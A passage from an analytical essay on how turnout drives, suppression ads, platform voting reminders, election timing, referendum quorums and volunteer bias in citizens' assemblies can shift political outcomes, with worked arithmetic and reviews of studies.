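Perhaps the best reason to doubt that mobilisation decides elections is that both sides do it. In the 2012 presidential election, the Obama and Romney campaigns tried to contact individual voters more than 400 million times, by phone, by post and at the door. Enos and Fowler estimated the combined effect by comparing people who lived in the same television market but in different states. Viewers around Denver, for example, see the same broadcasts whether they live in Colorado, where both campaigns worked hard to mobilise voters, or in Wyoming, where neither did.

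Enos and Fowler found that the campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states. They estimated that 2.6 million people voted nationally who would otherwise have stayed home. A typical eligible voter in the targeted states had received 7 to 10 phone calls, one or two pieces of mail and one or two visits. Earlier experiments had found average effects of 0.4 points for a call, 0.7 for a piece of mail and 1.0 for a visit. At those rates, ten calls, two pieces of mail and two visits would raise turnout by 7.4 points, which is in line with the measured effect, so repeated contacts seemed to work about as well as the first.

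The two campaigns also seemed about equally good at raising turnout. It rose by 11.3 points among the demographic groups most likely to be Republican and by 10.8 among those most likely to be Democratic. Enos and Fowler had asked 46 academics to predict the effects, and the median guess was 10.5 points for Obama's famously data-driven campaign but only 3.8 for Romney's. In *The surprising parity of the 2012 ground game* (2014), they acknowledged that other analysts disagreed. Aaron Strauss, using similar data, had found smaller effects overall and a notable advantage for Obama, while John Sides and Lynn Vavreck had found a small advantage for him that did not decide the election.

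None of this comes from a randomised experiment. People in a battleground state may vote more because the contest feels important there, whether or not a campaign contacts them. Enos and Fowler checked for this. Turnout on the two sides of the state lines was nearly the same in 2010, when there was no presidential campaign, and surveys from early 2012 found no greater interest in politics in the battleground states. But their longer comparison shows that turnout in the five most pivotal states was already between 1.7 and 5.8 points higher than elsewhere in presidential elections from 1980 to 2004, before ground campaigns reached their later scale. The gap was 9.1 points in 2008 and 6.9 in 2012. Some of the 7 to 8 points may therefore have causes other than phone calls and visits.

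Even if the estimate is somewhat too high, campaigns that cancel each other out could each change a result if the other side didn't campaign. Suppose that 60% of each side's supporters would vote without any campaign, and that only one side campaigns, raising its turnout by 10.8 points. Its turnout would then be 1.18 times the other side's. By the arithmetic in the first section, it would win even if opinion ran 46 to 54 against it. In 2012 each campaign could stop the other from gaining such an advantage because both had the money to compete and knew which states to fight over. Field offices, phone banks and doorstep canvassers are also hard to hide from an opponent.

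A platform acting alone may face no such rival. A selective reminder looks like an ordinary one to those who see it. As Zittrain put it, news feeds "have no baseline", so users have no standard version to compare with their own. A campaign that doesn't know about the reminder has no reason to answer it, and even if it knew, it would have to pay for every message it sent in reply. Another large platform might favour the other side, but there's no reason to expect it to be the same size or reach the same people.

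Ordinary campaigns do not necessarily weaken such a platform's influence. If one more contact adds as much as the last one did, as Enos and Fowler's estimates suggest, a reminder still has its effect on someone who has already received ten phone calls. Where the two campaigns' efforts cancel out, a small effect that nobody counters could decide the result. It would still be small, though. Enos and Fowler found no sign that Obama's online advertising had raised turnout, and each campaign spent less than $10 million online on registration and turnout, against more than $100 million on traditional methods. A platform would be using the weaker method, but with the advantages of secrecy and reach.

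### Discouraging the other side

Keeping an opponent at home changes the margin as much as turning out an extra supporter. The targeting rule also applies to demobilisation, except that the fall in turnout replaces the rise and p is the chance that the person backs the other side. Such attempts in 2016 are well documented. Kim and colleagues reproduce a Facebook advertisement in which the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, posed as a Black American group and told people to boycott the election. The agency found its audience using Facebook targeting terms such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X". A Florida man posing as Hillary Clinton's campaign urged people to avoid the queue and "vote from home", which was not possible. A federal court convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote.

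Reports in 2020 also alleged that Trump's 2016 campaign had singled out Black voters, under the label "Deterrence", for advertising meant to keep them at home. The campaign denied it. Brad Parscale, its digital director, had testified to Congress in 2017 that he did not target by race, according to a Common Dreams (2020) article that accused him of lying. Ms. Magazine judged that "Deterrence" probably contributed to the fall in Black turnout from 65% in 2012 to 59% in 2016. That fall is poor evidence of an effect, because Barack Obama was on the ballot in 2012 but not in 2016.

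Kim and colleagues tried to measure the effect directly. About 13,500 people, recruited to resemble the American voting-age population, installed software that recorded every advertisement they saw during the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers combined these records with a survey completed by 10,441 of the participants and with official data on who voted. They identified 59,771 suppression advertisements on Facebook, all from groups that had not reported their spending to the authorities. Non-white people in majority non-white counties of battleground states received more of these advertisements than others did, even after accounting for income, education and party.

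Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen at least one such advertisement and 67.75% among those who had seen none, a difference of 1.86 points. The researchers had reweighted the unexposed group to match the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including past voting. A stricter method, which kept only pairs of people identical on all 35, gave a difference of 5.7 points but discarded most of the data.

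This is evidence of an association, and Kim and colleagues advise caution about the cause. They argue that people cannot choose which advertisements they see, which removes one source of bias. But the advertisers and Facebook did choose who saw them, and may have picked people who were already less likely to vote in ways that the 35 characteristics miss. Two of the study's comparisons also do not fit its main claim well. People who saw suppression advertisements did not vote significantly less than people who saw other political advertisements. Their turnout also did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no political advertisements, the comparison where a discouraging effect should be easiest to recognise. However, the result passed a check against 2012 turnout, which the advertisements could not have affected.

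The definition of suppression also covers more than demobilisation. It includes advertisements for third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate aimed at that candidate's own side, as well as calls for a boycott and false information about voting. Promoting a third party encourages people to vote differently, so any effect would be at least partly persuasion.

The larger numbers from this study need even more care. In a press brief, Kim and colleagues equate the average effect with 4.7 million fewer votes. That is 1.9% of the entire adult population of roughly 250 million, so it describes what would have happened if every adult had seen such an advertisement and responded like the people in the study. They also report that turnout in the targeted group was 14.2% lower than among "their counterparts", who were white people in mostly white counties outside the battleground states who had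 not seen the advertisements. White and non-white turnout differed by about 12 points nationally in 2016, so this comparison mixes the effect of the advertisements with an existing gap.

Comparing exposed and unexposed people within the targeted group gives an estimated drop in turnout of 17.3 points, with a wide margin of error. It is hard to believe that a few weeks of Facebook advertisements changed turnout more than twice as much as an entire presidential ground campaign. In a randomised experiment, Acronym's 754 impressions per person lowered turnout among Trump leaners by an estimated 0.3 points, if at all. Kim and colleagues reply to such comparisons that averages over a broad population can hide large effects on a narrow target. That is possible, and Acronym did not try to talk anyone out of voting. But Aggarwal and colleagues think it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook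 advertising changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 result, and on present evidence they are probably right. The study by Kim and colleagues provides much more convincing evidence of who received the advertisements than of their effect.

### Has any platform done this?

Platforms have openly used their pages to get people to act politically. In January 2012, Google blacked out its home page logo to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill, and linked to a post urging users to petition Congress. Congress shelved the bill. Robert Epstein, a psychologist and former editor-in-chief of Psychology Today, is the main source of the accusation that Google has also secretly reminded one side to vote.

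In 2020, Epstein recruited 733 people of varied politics in Arizona, Florida and North Carolina and recorded what they saw on their computers. He claimed that from 26 to 29 October only the liberals among them received voting reminders on Google's home page. From midnight on the 29th until the end of election day, he said, all the recruits did. He believed he had caused the change by sending his findings to a New York Post reporter, because he thought Google could read the newspaper's email. Three Republican senators quoted his account in a U.S. Senate letter to Google (2020) and asked the company to explain.

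Before Epstein made this claim, Google had given the senators a general assurance that August that it does not modify its products to promote a political viewpoint. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had given Congress the same assurance. Epstein has continued to make similar claims. In written testimony for a hearing in Texas, Epstein (2024) said that Google was sending reminders to register to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans.

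Most published criticism of Epstein concerns his earlier work on search results, in which he estimated that biased results might have shifted between 2.6 and 10.4 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. According to Business Insider, that study drew on only 95 participants, with other participants on a crowdsourcing website judging whether the results were slanted, and Epstein discarded some results because they did not show enough bias. Pichai told Congress that Google had investigated the work and found its methodology flawed, as Government Technology reported in *Are Google Algorithms Steering Voters to the Left?* In the same article, Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA doubted that the search engine was hurting Republicans but said Epstein was looking at an important issue.

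Epstein defended the 2016 project in The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump's New Voter Fraud Claim*, saying that it had preserved 13,207 sets of search results and that he knew of no credible authority who had debunked it. But according to Salon (2019), he also told CNN that he had evidence of bias and none that Google had "manipulated anything". Likewise, even a perfectly accurate record of who saw the reminders would not establish why those people saw them.

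If none of several hundred conservatives saw a reminder that liberals saw, chance would be a poor explanation. But in the letter, Epstein does not say how many of the 733 were liberal or conservative, how many liberals saw the reminder, or whether the two groups used the same browsers and settings. A company that introduces a feature gradually, or shows it only to people with certain settings, could produce a political difference without looking at anyone's politics. The sudden change on the 29th fits both Epstein's theory and a reminder that reached everybody as election day approached.

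Epstein said that such targeting, if nationwide, could shift "millions of votes". With the 2010 Facebook effect and p = 0.8, gaining one million net votes would require reminding more than 400 million people, which is more than live in the United States. Spillover through friends would lower that number, but Google's home page does not show which friends have voted, and Facebook's version without friends' faces had no measurable effect on turnout. Repeated reminders might have a larger effect than a single one, but to shift millions of votes, their effect would have to be far larger than that of any platform reminder tested in an experiment.

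Even after everyone had begun to receive the reminder, Epstein called it a manipulation because of who uses Google. The targeting rule supports part of this. If 55% of the people who see a universal reminder favour one party, that party gains ten net votes for every hundred extra voters. Almost any reminder would cause this kind of accidental differential mobilisation, since hardly any service has users who divide exactly evenly. This is very different from showing reminders only to liberals.

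A one-sided prompt can appear without political targeting. On election day in November 2024, people who searched Google for where to vote for Harris saw a panel for finding their polling place, while people who searched for where to vote for Trump did not. MediaPost's *Google Debunks 'Where To Vote' Search Conspiracy* reports Google's explanation that Harris is also the name of a county in Texas. Searches for Vance, the name of Trump's running mate, brought up the panel too.

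## Does it matter to the decision who turns up?

A platform can change who votes without aiming its reminder at one side, if the reminder works better on some people than on others. Enos and Fowler, with Lynn Vavreck, reanalysed 24 randomised experiments on about 1.2 million voters. In each experiment, some people received a letter, a phone call or a knock on the door, and a control group received nothing. On average, the contact had a larger effect on people who were already likely to vote, so it widened the gap in turnout between likely and unlikely voters. People who organise turnout drives often expect the opposite, reasoning that regular voters will go to the polls anyway.

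Their test has three steps. The researchers use the control group to work out how well age, past voting and similar details predict whether a person votes. They then give everyone in the experiment a score, which is the estimated chance that this person would have voted without any contact, and express it in standard deviations from the average. Finally, they fit this equation:

turnout = α + β × contact + γ × score + δ × contact × score

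Contact is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for everyone else. The number β is the effect of contact on a person with an average score, and δ is how much that effect grows with each standard deviation of the score. Contact widened the gap if δ is above zero and narrowed it if δ is below zero.

*Five Studies on the Causes and Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) gives detailed results from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 26 interventions. The estimated gap widened in 18 of them, nine significantly, and narrowed significantly in only two. Across the pooled data, contact raised turnout by 3.3 percentage points for the average person, by 4.1 for people two standard deviations above the average score, and by 2.5 for people two below. The researchers left out interventions that had not measurably raised turnout, so these figures apply only to interventions that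 did.

The most powerful intervention was the "Neighbors" postcard, which went to registered voters in Michigan before a low-profile primary election in 2006 and showed which of their neighbours had voted in the past. It raised turnout by 8 points for the average recipient, 11.2 points at the upper end of the scale and 4.8 points at the lower end.

Part of the explanation is that likely voters are easier to reach. In an experiment in New Haven, people whose score was one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to talk to a canvasser at the door and 12 percentage points more likely to be reached by phone. A banner on a web page doesn't depend on anyone answering the door, but it still misses people who don't open the page.

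### Which people can a message move?

Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009) argue in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?* that a turnout drive affects only people who are close to indifferent about voting. In their model, each person has a lasting inclination to vote, and votes if it exceeds a threshold that depends on how much interest the election arouses. A phone call adds a small push, which makes no difference to someone far above or far below the threshold.

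The people near the threshold for voting change from one election to the next. In a presidential election, regular voters are well above it, and a push may be just enough to get someone who rarely votes to turn out. In an obscure primary, the same push isn't enough for that person, but some regular voters are undecided about whether to vote. The same phone call could therefore narrow the turnout gap between regular and rare voters in a presidential election and widen it in a primary.

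Similarly, in the standard statistical model of turnout, a small push changes a person's chance of voting, P, roughly in proportion to P × (1 − P). That product is 0.25 for someone with an even chance of voting and 0.09 for someone whose chance is 10% or 90%.

Arceneaux and Nickerson tested their account on 11 randomised experiments with door-to-door canvassing. As they expected, canvassing was better at bringing out unlikely voters in high-profile elections than in low-profile ones. The results for the Neighbors postcard fit this too. In *Social pressure and voting*, Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017) tested the postcard in a hotly contested recall election. The effect was smaller than in the earlier low-profile election but still sizeable, especially among unlikely voters. Fowler also reports that the widening was greatest in low-profile elections, although on average it persisted in high-profile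 ones.

*A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, a reanalysis of 240 field experiments, reports that turnout messages have less effect in American midterm and presidential elections than in less prominent ones, because people are already paying attention and many other messages compete for their attention. For someone trying to change a result by raising turnout, the same message would therefore be more effective in a local vote than in a presidential election.

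More recent evidence only partly supports this account. In *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?*, Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025) analysed 122 experiments with 256 treatments. They divided people into five bands by their chance of voting, instead of assuming that the effect rises or falls in a straight line. Contact worked best on people in the middle. Canvassers and callers reached likely voters more often, but reaching them had the least effect. These results support the idea of a threshold, but the pattern was the same in prominent and obscure elections, where Arceneaux and Nickerson would expect it to shift. The researchers also found the pattern only in the United States.

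They also dispute that turnout drives make the electorate less representative. In their illustration, half of all citizens have only a 10% chance of voting, and they make up 16.7% of voters. If a drive raises everyone's turnout by 6 points, their share grows to 22.2%, because the same increase is proportionally larger for people who rarely vote. Unlikely voters' share can grow even when a drive raises turnout somewhat more among likely voters. Measured this way, the 256 treatments made the electorate more representative on average.

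Fowler had anticipated the problem in the introduction to his dissertation. He imagines two groups of equal size, say 100 people each, of whom 80% and 20% vote. A turnout drive brings out ten more people from the first group and five more from the second. The first group's lead grows from 60 votes to 65, while its share of the vote falls from 80% to 78%.

The Neighbors postcard seems to have had both effects. It raised turnout more among likely voters than among unlikely ones, but the people it added were still less like habitual voters than the existing electorate was. Without any contact, turnout in that experiment would have averaged 30%, rising by about 13 points with each standard deviation of the score. The people who would have voted anyway were therefore about 0.43 standard deviations above the sample's average (0.13 ÷ 0.30), while the extra voters were only about 0.20 above it (0.016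 ÷ 0.080). So the two teams' conclusions are less opposed than they sound. But the result of an election between two options depends on which option the extra voters prefer, and neither measure captures that.

### The same reminder for everyone

In *Social Endorsement Cues and Political Participation*, Bond, Settle and colleagues (2017) broke down the results of Facebook's 2010 reminder experiment and found that the effect of seeing friends' endorsements varied with users' demographic and social characteristics. It also differed between political expression, looking for information and voting. The users most willing to announce that they had voted may not have been the ones the message brought to the polls.

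A reminder sent to every user can also favour one side because of who uses the platform, as Epstein argued about Google. During the 2016 campaign, Benton's *How Facebook could swing the election* summarised a press article arguing that Facebook's reminders would mostly bring out Democrats because its users were disproportionately young and female, which the article called an accident of demographics. By the same reasoning, a reminder on Airbnb, popular among older white adults, would help Republicans.

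This argument assumes that all users respond equally. If they don't, a reminder to vote can add more votes for the party with fewer users. On a platform where 55% of users lean Democratic and 45% lean Republican, a reminder that raises turnout by 0.3 points among the Democrats and 0.5 among the Republicans would add 165 Democratic votes and 225 Republican ones per 100,000 users. Such a difference in response is conceivable, since Tomas-Valiente and colleagues found that turnout drives worked best on people aged 55 to 75 and about equally well on men and women. A young audience might then yield fewer extra votes than its size suggests.

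Direct evidence about the parties points to a smaller difference. In a preliminary analysis, Fowler found little sign that Democrats were easier to mobilise than Republicans, though both were much easier to mobilise than people registered with neither party. If that also holds online, the side that gains would be the one with more supporters in the audience. In that case, Benton's summary is right about the likely direction, but it doesn't measure the votes involved, and a modest skew in the audience combined with an effect of a few votes per thousand gives a small net gain.

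### Do the extra voters want something different?

Adding people to an electorate changes a decision only if they want something different from the people already voting, and if there are enough of them. For an option A,

change in A's share = (new voters ÷ all voters) × (A's support among new voters − A's support among existing voters)

If new voters make up a fifth of the total and their support for A is 10 points higher than existing voters', A's share rises by 2 points. Much of the disagreement in the research arises because studies look at situations where the new voters' share of the total, the gap in support, or both are very different.

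Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon, in *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment*, compared the actual ballots of people who had and had not received a reminder about a June 2014 online vote on public spending in the state of Rio Grande do Sul. They randomly assigned 43,384 people to a control group or to one of three groups that received emails and a text message. Before decrypting the votes, the state agency removed everything that identified a voter except their group, so the researchers could compare how the groups voted without identifying individuals.

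The messages raised turnout from 22.6% to 27.3%, a large effect for a reminder. Plain information worked at least as well as an appeal to make government work on the voter's priorities, and better than a mention of lottery tickets for those who voted. But the messages didn't detectably change voters' choices. Support for spending on health, infrastructure and security differed by less than a point between people who received messages and people who didn't, and the average cost of the projects they chose was nearly the same.

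This is less reassuring than it sounds. The experiment was likely to detect a gap in preferences only if the extra voters differed from regular ones by around 19 points. The extra voters made up about 17% of voters in the groups that received messages, so even a gap of that size would have moved the result by only about 3 points. The experiment also included only people who had taken part in the online vote in the previous two years and had given their contact details. The extra voters had therefore only needed a reminder that year, and they had less reason to differ from regular voters than people who never vote.

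### When nearly everyone has to vote

Compulsory voting brings in far more people than any reminder. Australian states introduced it at different times, from Queensland in 1914 to South Australia in 1941, and fined people who stayed away without a valid excuse. Fowler used these dates to compare each state's change in voting with the changes in the other states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the states would have followed parallel trends if none had changed the law. His data cover 85 state assembly elections between 1910 and 1950.

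Compulsory voting raised turnout from 67% to 91%, and the Labor Party's share of the vote rose from 44% to 53%. To produce that rise, about 78% of the new voters must have supported Labor, compared with 44% of the existing ones. Few turnout effects in this literature are as large, and this one would have been enough to change which side governed in many state assemblies.

Fowler had unusually good evidence of why the new voters were so different. In Victoria's 1877 election, 66% of eligible property owners voted, but only 18% of other eligible men, who had to pay a shilling to register. He also compared the electoral roll of one city, Bendigo, with a list of the men who voted in an 1899 referendum. Registration was free by then, but owners were still about 10 percentage points more likely to vote than occupiers, and men in more valuable homes voted more often. Wealth also divided the parties,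 with Labor drawing its support from the working class.

The 9-point estimate is imprecise. Two standard errors on either side give a range from about 3 to 16 points, and with only six states even that range may be too narrow. The effect on Labor's vote remained statistically significant when Fowler calculated the uncertainty in several other ways, and the result hardly changed when he let each state follow its own trend. The evidence for an effect on Labor's share of seats is weaker. Fowler estimates that effect at 7 points and calls it significant, but its standard error is 4.8, so a range of two standard errors on either side includes zero.

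Policy may have changed too. Fowler compared Australia with a weighted mixture of other developed countries, chosen to resemble it before voting in national elections became compulsory in 1924, and found that compulsory voting increased pension spending. The conservative Nationalist Party won the elections before and after the reform. In 1922 it campaigned against "class legislation", and in 1925 it declared that workers' wages were too low to protect them from sickness, unemployment and old age. One change of tone proves little, but it shows how new voters could affect a decision without replacing the people who make it. The parties had not foreseen who would gain. Queensland's Liberal government introduced compulsory voting partly because it thought Labor was better at getting its supporters to the polls.

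### Why simulations find so little

Researchers who simulate full turnout in modern elections usually find smaller effects. In *What If Everyone Voted?* (2003), Jack Citrin, Eric Schickler and John Sides combined exit polls with census surveys to estimate how non-voters would have voted in American Senate elections over three election cycles. Non-voters were consistently more Democratic than voters, but the differences were generally small, and full turnout would have changed the winner in very few races. Among the survey studies Fowler reviews, some found that higher turnout gives left-wing parties a significant advantage, some a slight one and some none.

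The formula shows how these results can fit with the Australian one. The American row in the table is hypothetical. It uses Fowler's figure that 38% of eligible citizens did not vote in 2008, and assumes that nonvoters' support for a party differed from voters' by 5 points.

| Case | New voters as a share of all voters | Difference in support | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory voting in Australian states | 26% | 34 points | 9 points |
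| Full turnout in the United States in 2008, hypothetical | 38% | 5 points | 1.9 points |
| Reminders in Brazil, largest estimated difference | 17% | 5 points | 0.8 points |

The American change involves the largest share of new voters but has a much smaller effect than the Australian one, because the new voters' opinions are closer to everyone else's. A shift of 1.9 points would reverse a result of 51.5 to 48.5 and leave one of 53 to 47 standing. If most races are not close, a simulation can find a real difference between voters and non-voters and still report hardly any changed winners. (The Brazilian estimate is for spending outside the three most popular areas, and chance could easily explain it.)

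Fowler also objects that survey studies typically infer what non-voters would do from people who resemble them but chose to vote, and that this choice may itself reflect a difference in politics. The objection is fair, because two people of the same age and income may differ in how well they think the parties serve them. But his own evidence comes from a society where class divided voters from non-voters, and one party from the other, unusually sharply. It shows that full turnout can change results a great deal, but not that it would do so where non-voters hold much the same views as voters.

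The people affected by a smaller change in turnout may also differ from non-voters as a whole. Some Americans vote or abstain depending on things such as the weather or whether a local election coincides with a national one. In three separate tests, Fowler found that these people were more Democratic than regular voters. This seems to conflict with the finding that turnout drives have the largest effect on likely voters, who are wealthier and slightly more Republican. Fowler suggests that different causes may affect different people. For example, rain may keep more poor people at home, while a canvasser may bring out more rich people. Predicting the effect of a change in turnout therefore requires knowing what caused it.

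### Choosing the day

Officials can change turnout by choosing when to hold an election. Many American towns and school districts hold "off-cycle" elections, on a different day from national ones, and far fewer people vote in them. Sarah Anzia argues that these elections favour organised groups, whose members have a stake in the result and vote whatever the date.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a town has 10,000 eligible voters, 500 of whom belong to an organised group. In the group, 80% of members vote in every election, all for the same candidate. The other 9,500 people favour the opponent by 55% to 45%.

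| | On the day of a national election | Off-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among everyone else | 60% | 15% |
| Group members who vote | 400 | 400 |
| Group's share of all voters | 6.6% | 21.9% |
| Vote for the group's candidate | 48.6% | 57.0% |

The group's candidate loses if the election is held on the national date and wins comfortably if it is held off-cycle, although opinions and the group's 400 loyal voters are the same in both cases. This happens even if turnout falls evenly across the rest of the town.

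In *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011), Anzia tested the argument on American school districts, where teachers' unions are usually the best-organised group. Districts with off-cycle elections paid experienced teachers over 3% more than districts that voted on the national date. Districts that choose different dates may differ in other ways, so her later study of a 2006 Texas law is stronger evidence. The law forced about a fifth of the state's school districts to move to the national date, and those districts then gave their teachers smaller pay rises than the others did.

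Fowler, however, lists a 2011 study of election timing by Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen among those that found small effects. *Who Votes* (2022), by Zoltan Hajnal, Vladimir Kogan and Agustin Markarian, found that holding local elections in Californian cities together with national ones made the voters considerably more representative in race, age and party. It does not show that the cities then decided differently. The effect on decisions should be largest on questions such as teachers' pay, where one organised group cares a great deal and nobody is organised against it. Many of the questions a town council decides are not like this.

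### When staying at home counts as a vote

In the cases so far, a person who stayed at home had no effect on the result. Staying at home can affect the result when there is a turnout quorum, a rule that a vote counts only if some minimum share of eligible voters take part. Under Article 75 of Italy's constitution, for example, a referendum repeals a law only if a majority of eligible voters take part and a majority of the valid votes are in favour.

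In a referendum that requires a minimum turnout, 40% of the electorate might support a repeal and vote, while 20% oppose it. If the opponents vote, turnout is 60% and the repeal passes by two to one. If they stay at home, turnout falls to 40%, which is too low, and the repeal fails. The smaller side wins by not voting, because its "no" votes would have supplied the turnout that the other side needed. The remaining 40% of the electorate, who would have stayed at home anyway and may have no opinion on the question, also help the opponents by keeping turnout low.

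Italy voted on five such proposals on 8 and 9 June 2025. Four would have strengthened workers' rights, and the fifth would have cut the time most foreign adults must live in Italy before applying for citizenship from ten years to five. Parties in the governing coalition encouraged people to abstain. Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, said she would go to her polling station but not take a ballot paper, which meant she would not count towards the quorum. Large majorities of voters supported all five proposals, including roughly two-thirds for the one on citizenship. But only about 30% of the electorate took part, so all five failed.

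The result doesn't show how much the calls for abstention mattered, because the count doesn't separate the opponents who stayed away on purpose from people who were not interested or didn't know about the vote. The majorities in favour are also a poor guide to public opinion, since opponents had good reason not to vote. Supporters needed roughly ten million more voters, so a reminder that adds a few voters per thousand would not have changed the outcome.

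A quorum can make it much easier to defeat a proposal by influencing who votes. In an ordinary vote, someone who wanted the proposal to fail would have to work out who supports it and discourage only those people, since keeping opponents at home would help it pass. But when turnout is only just above a quorum, keeping anyone at home helps to defeat the proposal, so they would not need to know what anybody thinks. A neutral reminder to vote can help a proposal pass by raising turnout to the quorum, even if most of the extra voters oppose it, provided that supporters still have the majority.

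## Who ends up in a citizens' assembly, and who can influence that?

A citizens' assembly usually has about a hundred members, so replacing two or three of them can have as much effect as thousands of extra votes in an election. Its organisers also have more control over participation than anyone has in an open vote. They decide whom to invite, what the invitation says, which traits the membership must match and who replaces a member who leaves.

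### From 30,000 letters to the last weekend

Climate Assembly UK shows how few people respond to an invitation. Six committees of the House of Commons set it up to advise on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. In November 2019, Parliament sent letters to 30,000 addresses. It drew 80% of them at random from all UK household addresses and 20% from the most deprived areas, where organisers expect fewer people to reply. According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, 1,748 people said they were interested and free on the dates. That is a response rate of 5.8%, within the usual British range of 3 to 7%.

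Those who replied also gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education and address, and said how concerned they were about climate change. The Sortition Foundation, an organisation that recruits members for assemblies, then used a computer to randomly draw a group of 110 that matched the UK population on these traits. This kind of draw is called a stratified lottery, and choosing decision-makers by lot in general is called sortition.

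*Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that 23 of the people drawn withdrew before the assembly started. The organisers replaced them with similar people from the reserve list.

| Step | Number | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 30,000 | – |
| People willing and free to take part | 1,748 | 5.8% |
| People drawn by the lottery | 110 | 6.3% |
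| Members who came to the first weekend, after replacements | 108 | 98% |
| Members who took part in the last weekend | 103 | 95% |

Both big reductions come early, but only the second was random. First, 94% of the letters brought no volunteer because of the choices people made. The lottery then turned away 94% of the volunteers, within limits that the organisers had published.

### What quotas correct and what they miss

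Some groups decline invitations more often than others, so if organisers drew names from the volunteers, the panel would probably be older and more educated than the public, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). Quotas correct this by setting a minimum and a maximum number of members from each group. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

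Quotas don't affect which members of a group volunteer. Suppose organisers invite 30,000 people to consider a proposal, A, and exactly half of them lean towards it. If 5% of that half accept and 4% of the other half do, the pool has 750 people who lean towards A and 600 who don't. About 56% of the volunteers then lean towards A, although those invited were evenly divided. The organisers could fill every quota for age, sex and region from this pool and still have a panel that leans towards A.

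Quotas help surprisingly little here, even when the traits are related to opinion, because the people who volunteer within each group are still those who were more willing to take part. Suppose the young and the old are equally numerous, and 60% of the young and 40% of the old lean towards A. With the same acceptance rates, A's support is 65% among young volunteers and 45% among old ones. If each age group gets half the places, 55.3% of the panel supports A, compared with 55.6% without the quota.

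On a panel of 99, A would have about 55 supporters on average. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about five, so A would have a majority on roughly seven out of eight such panels, instead of one in two.

A much smaller effect can be enough to change a decision. If a panel of 99 splits 47 to 52 against A, replacing three of the 52 with supporters of A turns the result into 50 to 49 in its favour. To gain three seats on average when the public is evenly divided, A's supporters would need to accept at a rate of 4.5% against 4%. This half-point gap matters because so few people accept. Facebook's 2010 reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. In an election with 50% turnout, the same increase on only one side would move the result by 0.2 points. If acceptance among A's supporters rose by that amount, from 4% to 4.39%, A would gain more than two of the 99 seats on average.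 It is uncertain whether any message could do this, since taking part in an assembly takes several weekends and voting takes an hour.

The obvious remedy is a quota on opinion. Climate Assembly UK had one for concern about climate change, with targets from a national Ipsos MORI poll. Elstub and colleagues note that most assemblies outside the UK don't set quotas on opinion, and recommend them for assemblies in general. The imbalance may also extend to members' wider political views. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) says that assemblies have seldom selected on political views and have been politically unbalanced as a result. The British panel it describes had quotas for both climate concern and political views.

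An opinion quota balances an assembly only on the question that organisers ask, and only at the level of detail they use. Climate Assembly UK deliberately took three extra people from the two least concerned groups combined, which ended up slightly over-represented, with 19 of the 108 members. But 16 of the 19 were "not very concerned" and only three were "not at all concerned", when a proportional share of the "not at all concerned" would have been five or six. Balancing levels of concern may also leave views on policy unbalanced, because two people who are equally worried about the climate may disagree about whether to tax flights.

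*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) notes that organisers must choose a list of traits before they can use quota methods, and reports two survey experiments on which traits make people feel that a member represents them. An organiser who wanted a particular result could leave out the one trait that separates its supporters from its opponents, and the panel would still match the public on every trait in the published table.

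### Why people decline, and why they drop out

People who ignore an invitation don't fill in a questionnaire, so organisers know much less about them than about volunteers. Organisers can still make taking part more affordable. Climate Assembly UK paid members £150 per weekend and covered their travel, accommodation, meals and any childcare they needed. Members could take the money as shopping vouchers if cash might have reduced their welfare benefits.

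The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 did not pay its members. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process* reports that RED C, the firm that recruited them, had repeatedly asked it to. RED C argued that payment would bring in a somewhat more representative group, with fewer people who came because they enjoyed political debate. The chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, maintained that it had been right not to pay. RED C's view deserves some weight because its interviewers heard people refuse, but it is a professional judgement, not the result of a trial. The Irish assembly lost many more members than the British one, but it also lasted far longer and recruited differently, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of pay.

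The wording of the invitation may matter too. The British letter asked people to join an assembly on how the UK should tackle climate change. Elstub and colleagues recommend saying as little as possible about the topic, so that people who already care about it aren't the most likely to reply, and so that members don't read up on it beforehand. This seems sensible, though their evaluation relied on surveys, interviews and observation, so it can't show how a vaguer letter would have changed who volunteered. People may also be less willing to give up their weekends if the purpose isn't explained.

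There is better evidence about dropout, because organisers already know the traits of the people they have chosen. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates in 3 American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education were more likely to drop out, and the pattern was broadly similar in both countries. The researchers suggest that anyone may face an illness, a cancelled babysitter, a last-minute shift at work or a transport problem, but that people with less money find it harder to come anyway. If so, paying for childcare and travel affects who stays as well as who accepts. An assembly that was balanced when it was selected can lose that balance by its first morning, and further dropouts can add to the imbalance over a long process.

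### Seven replacements in Ireland

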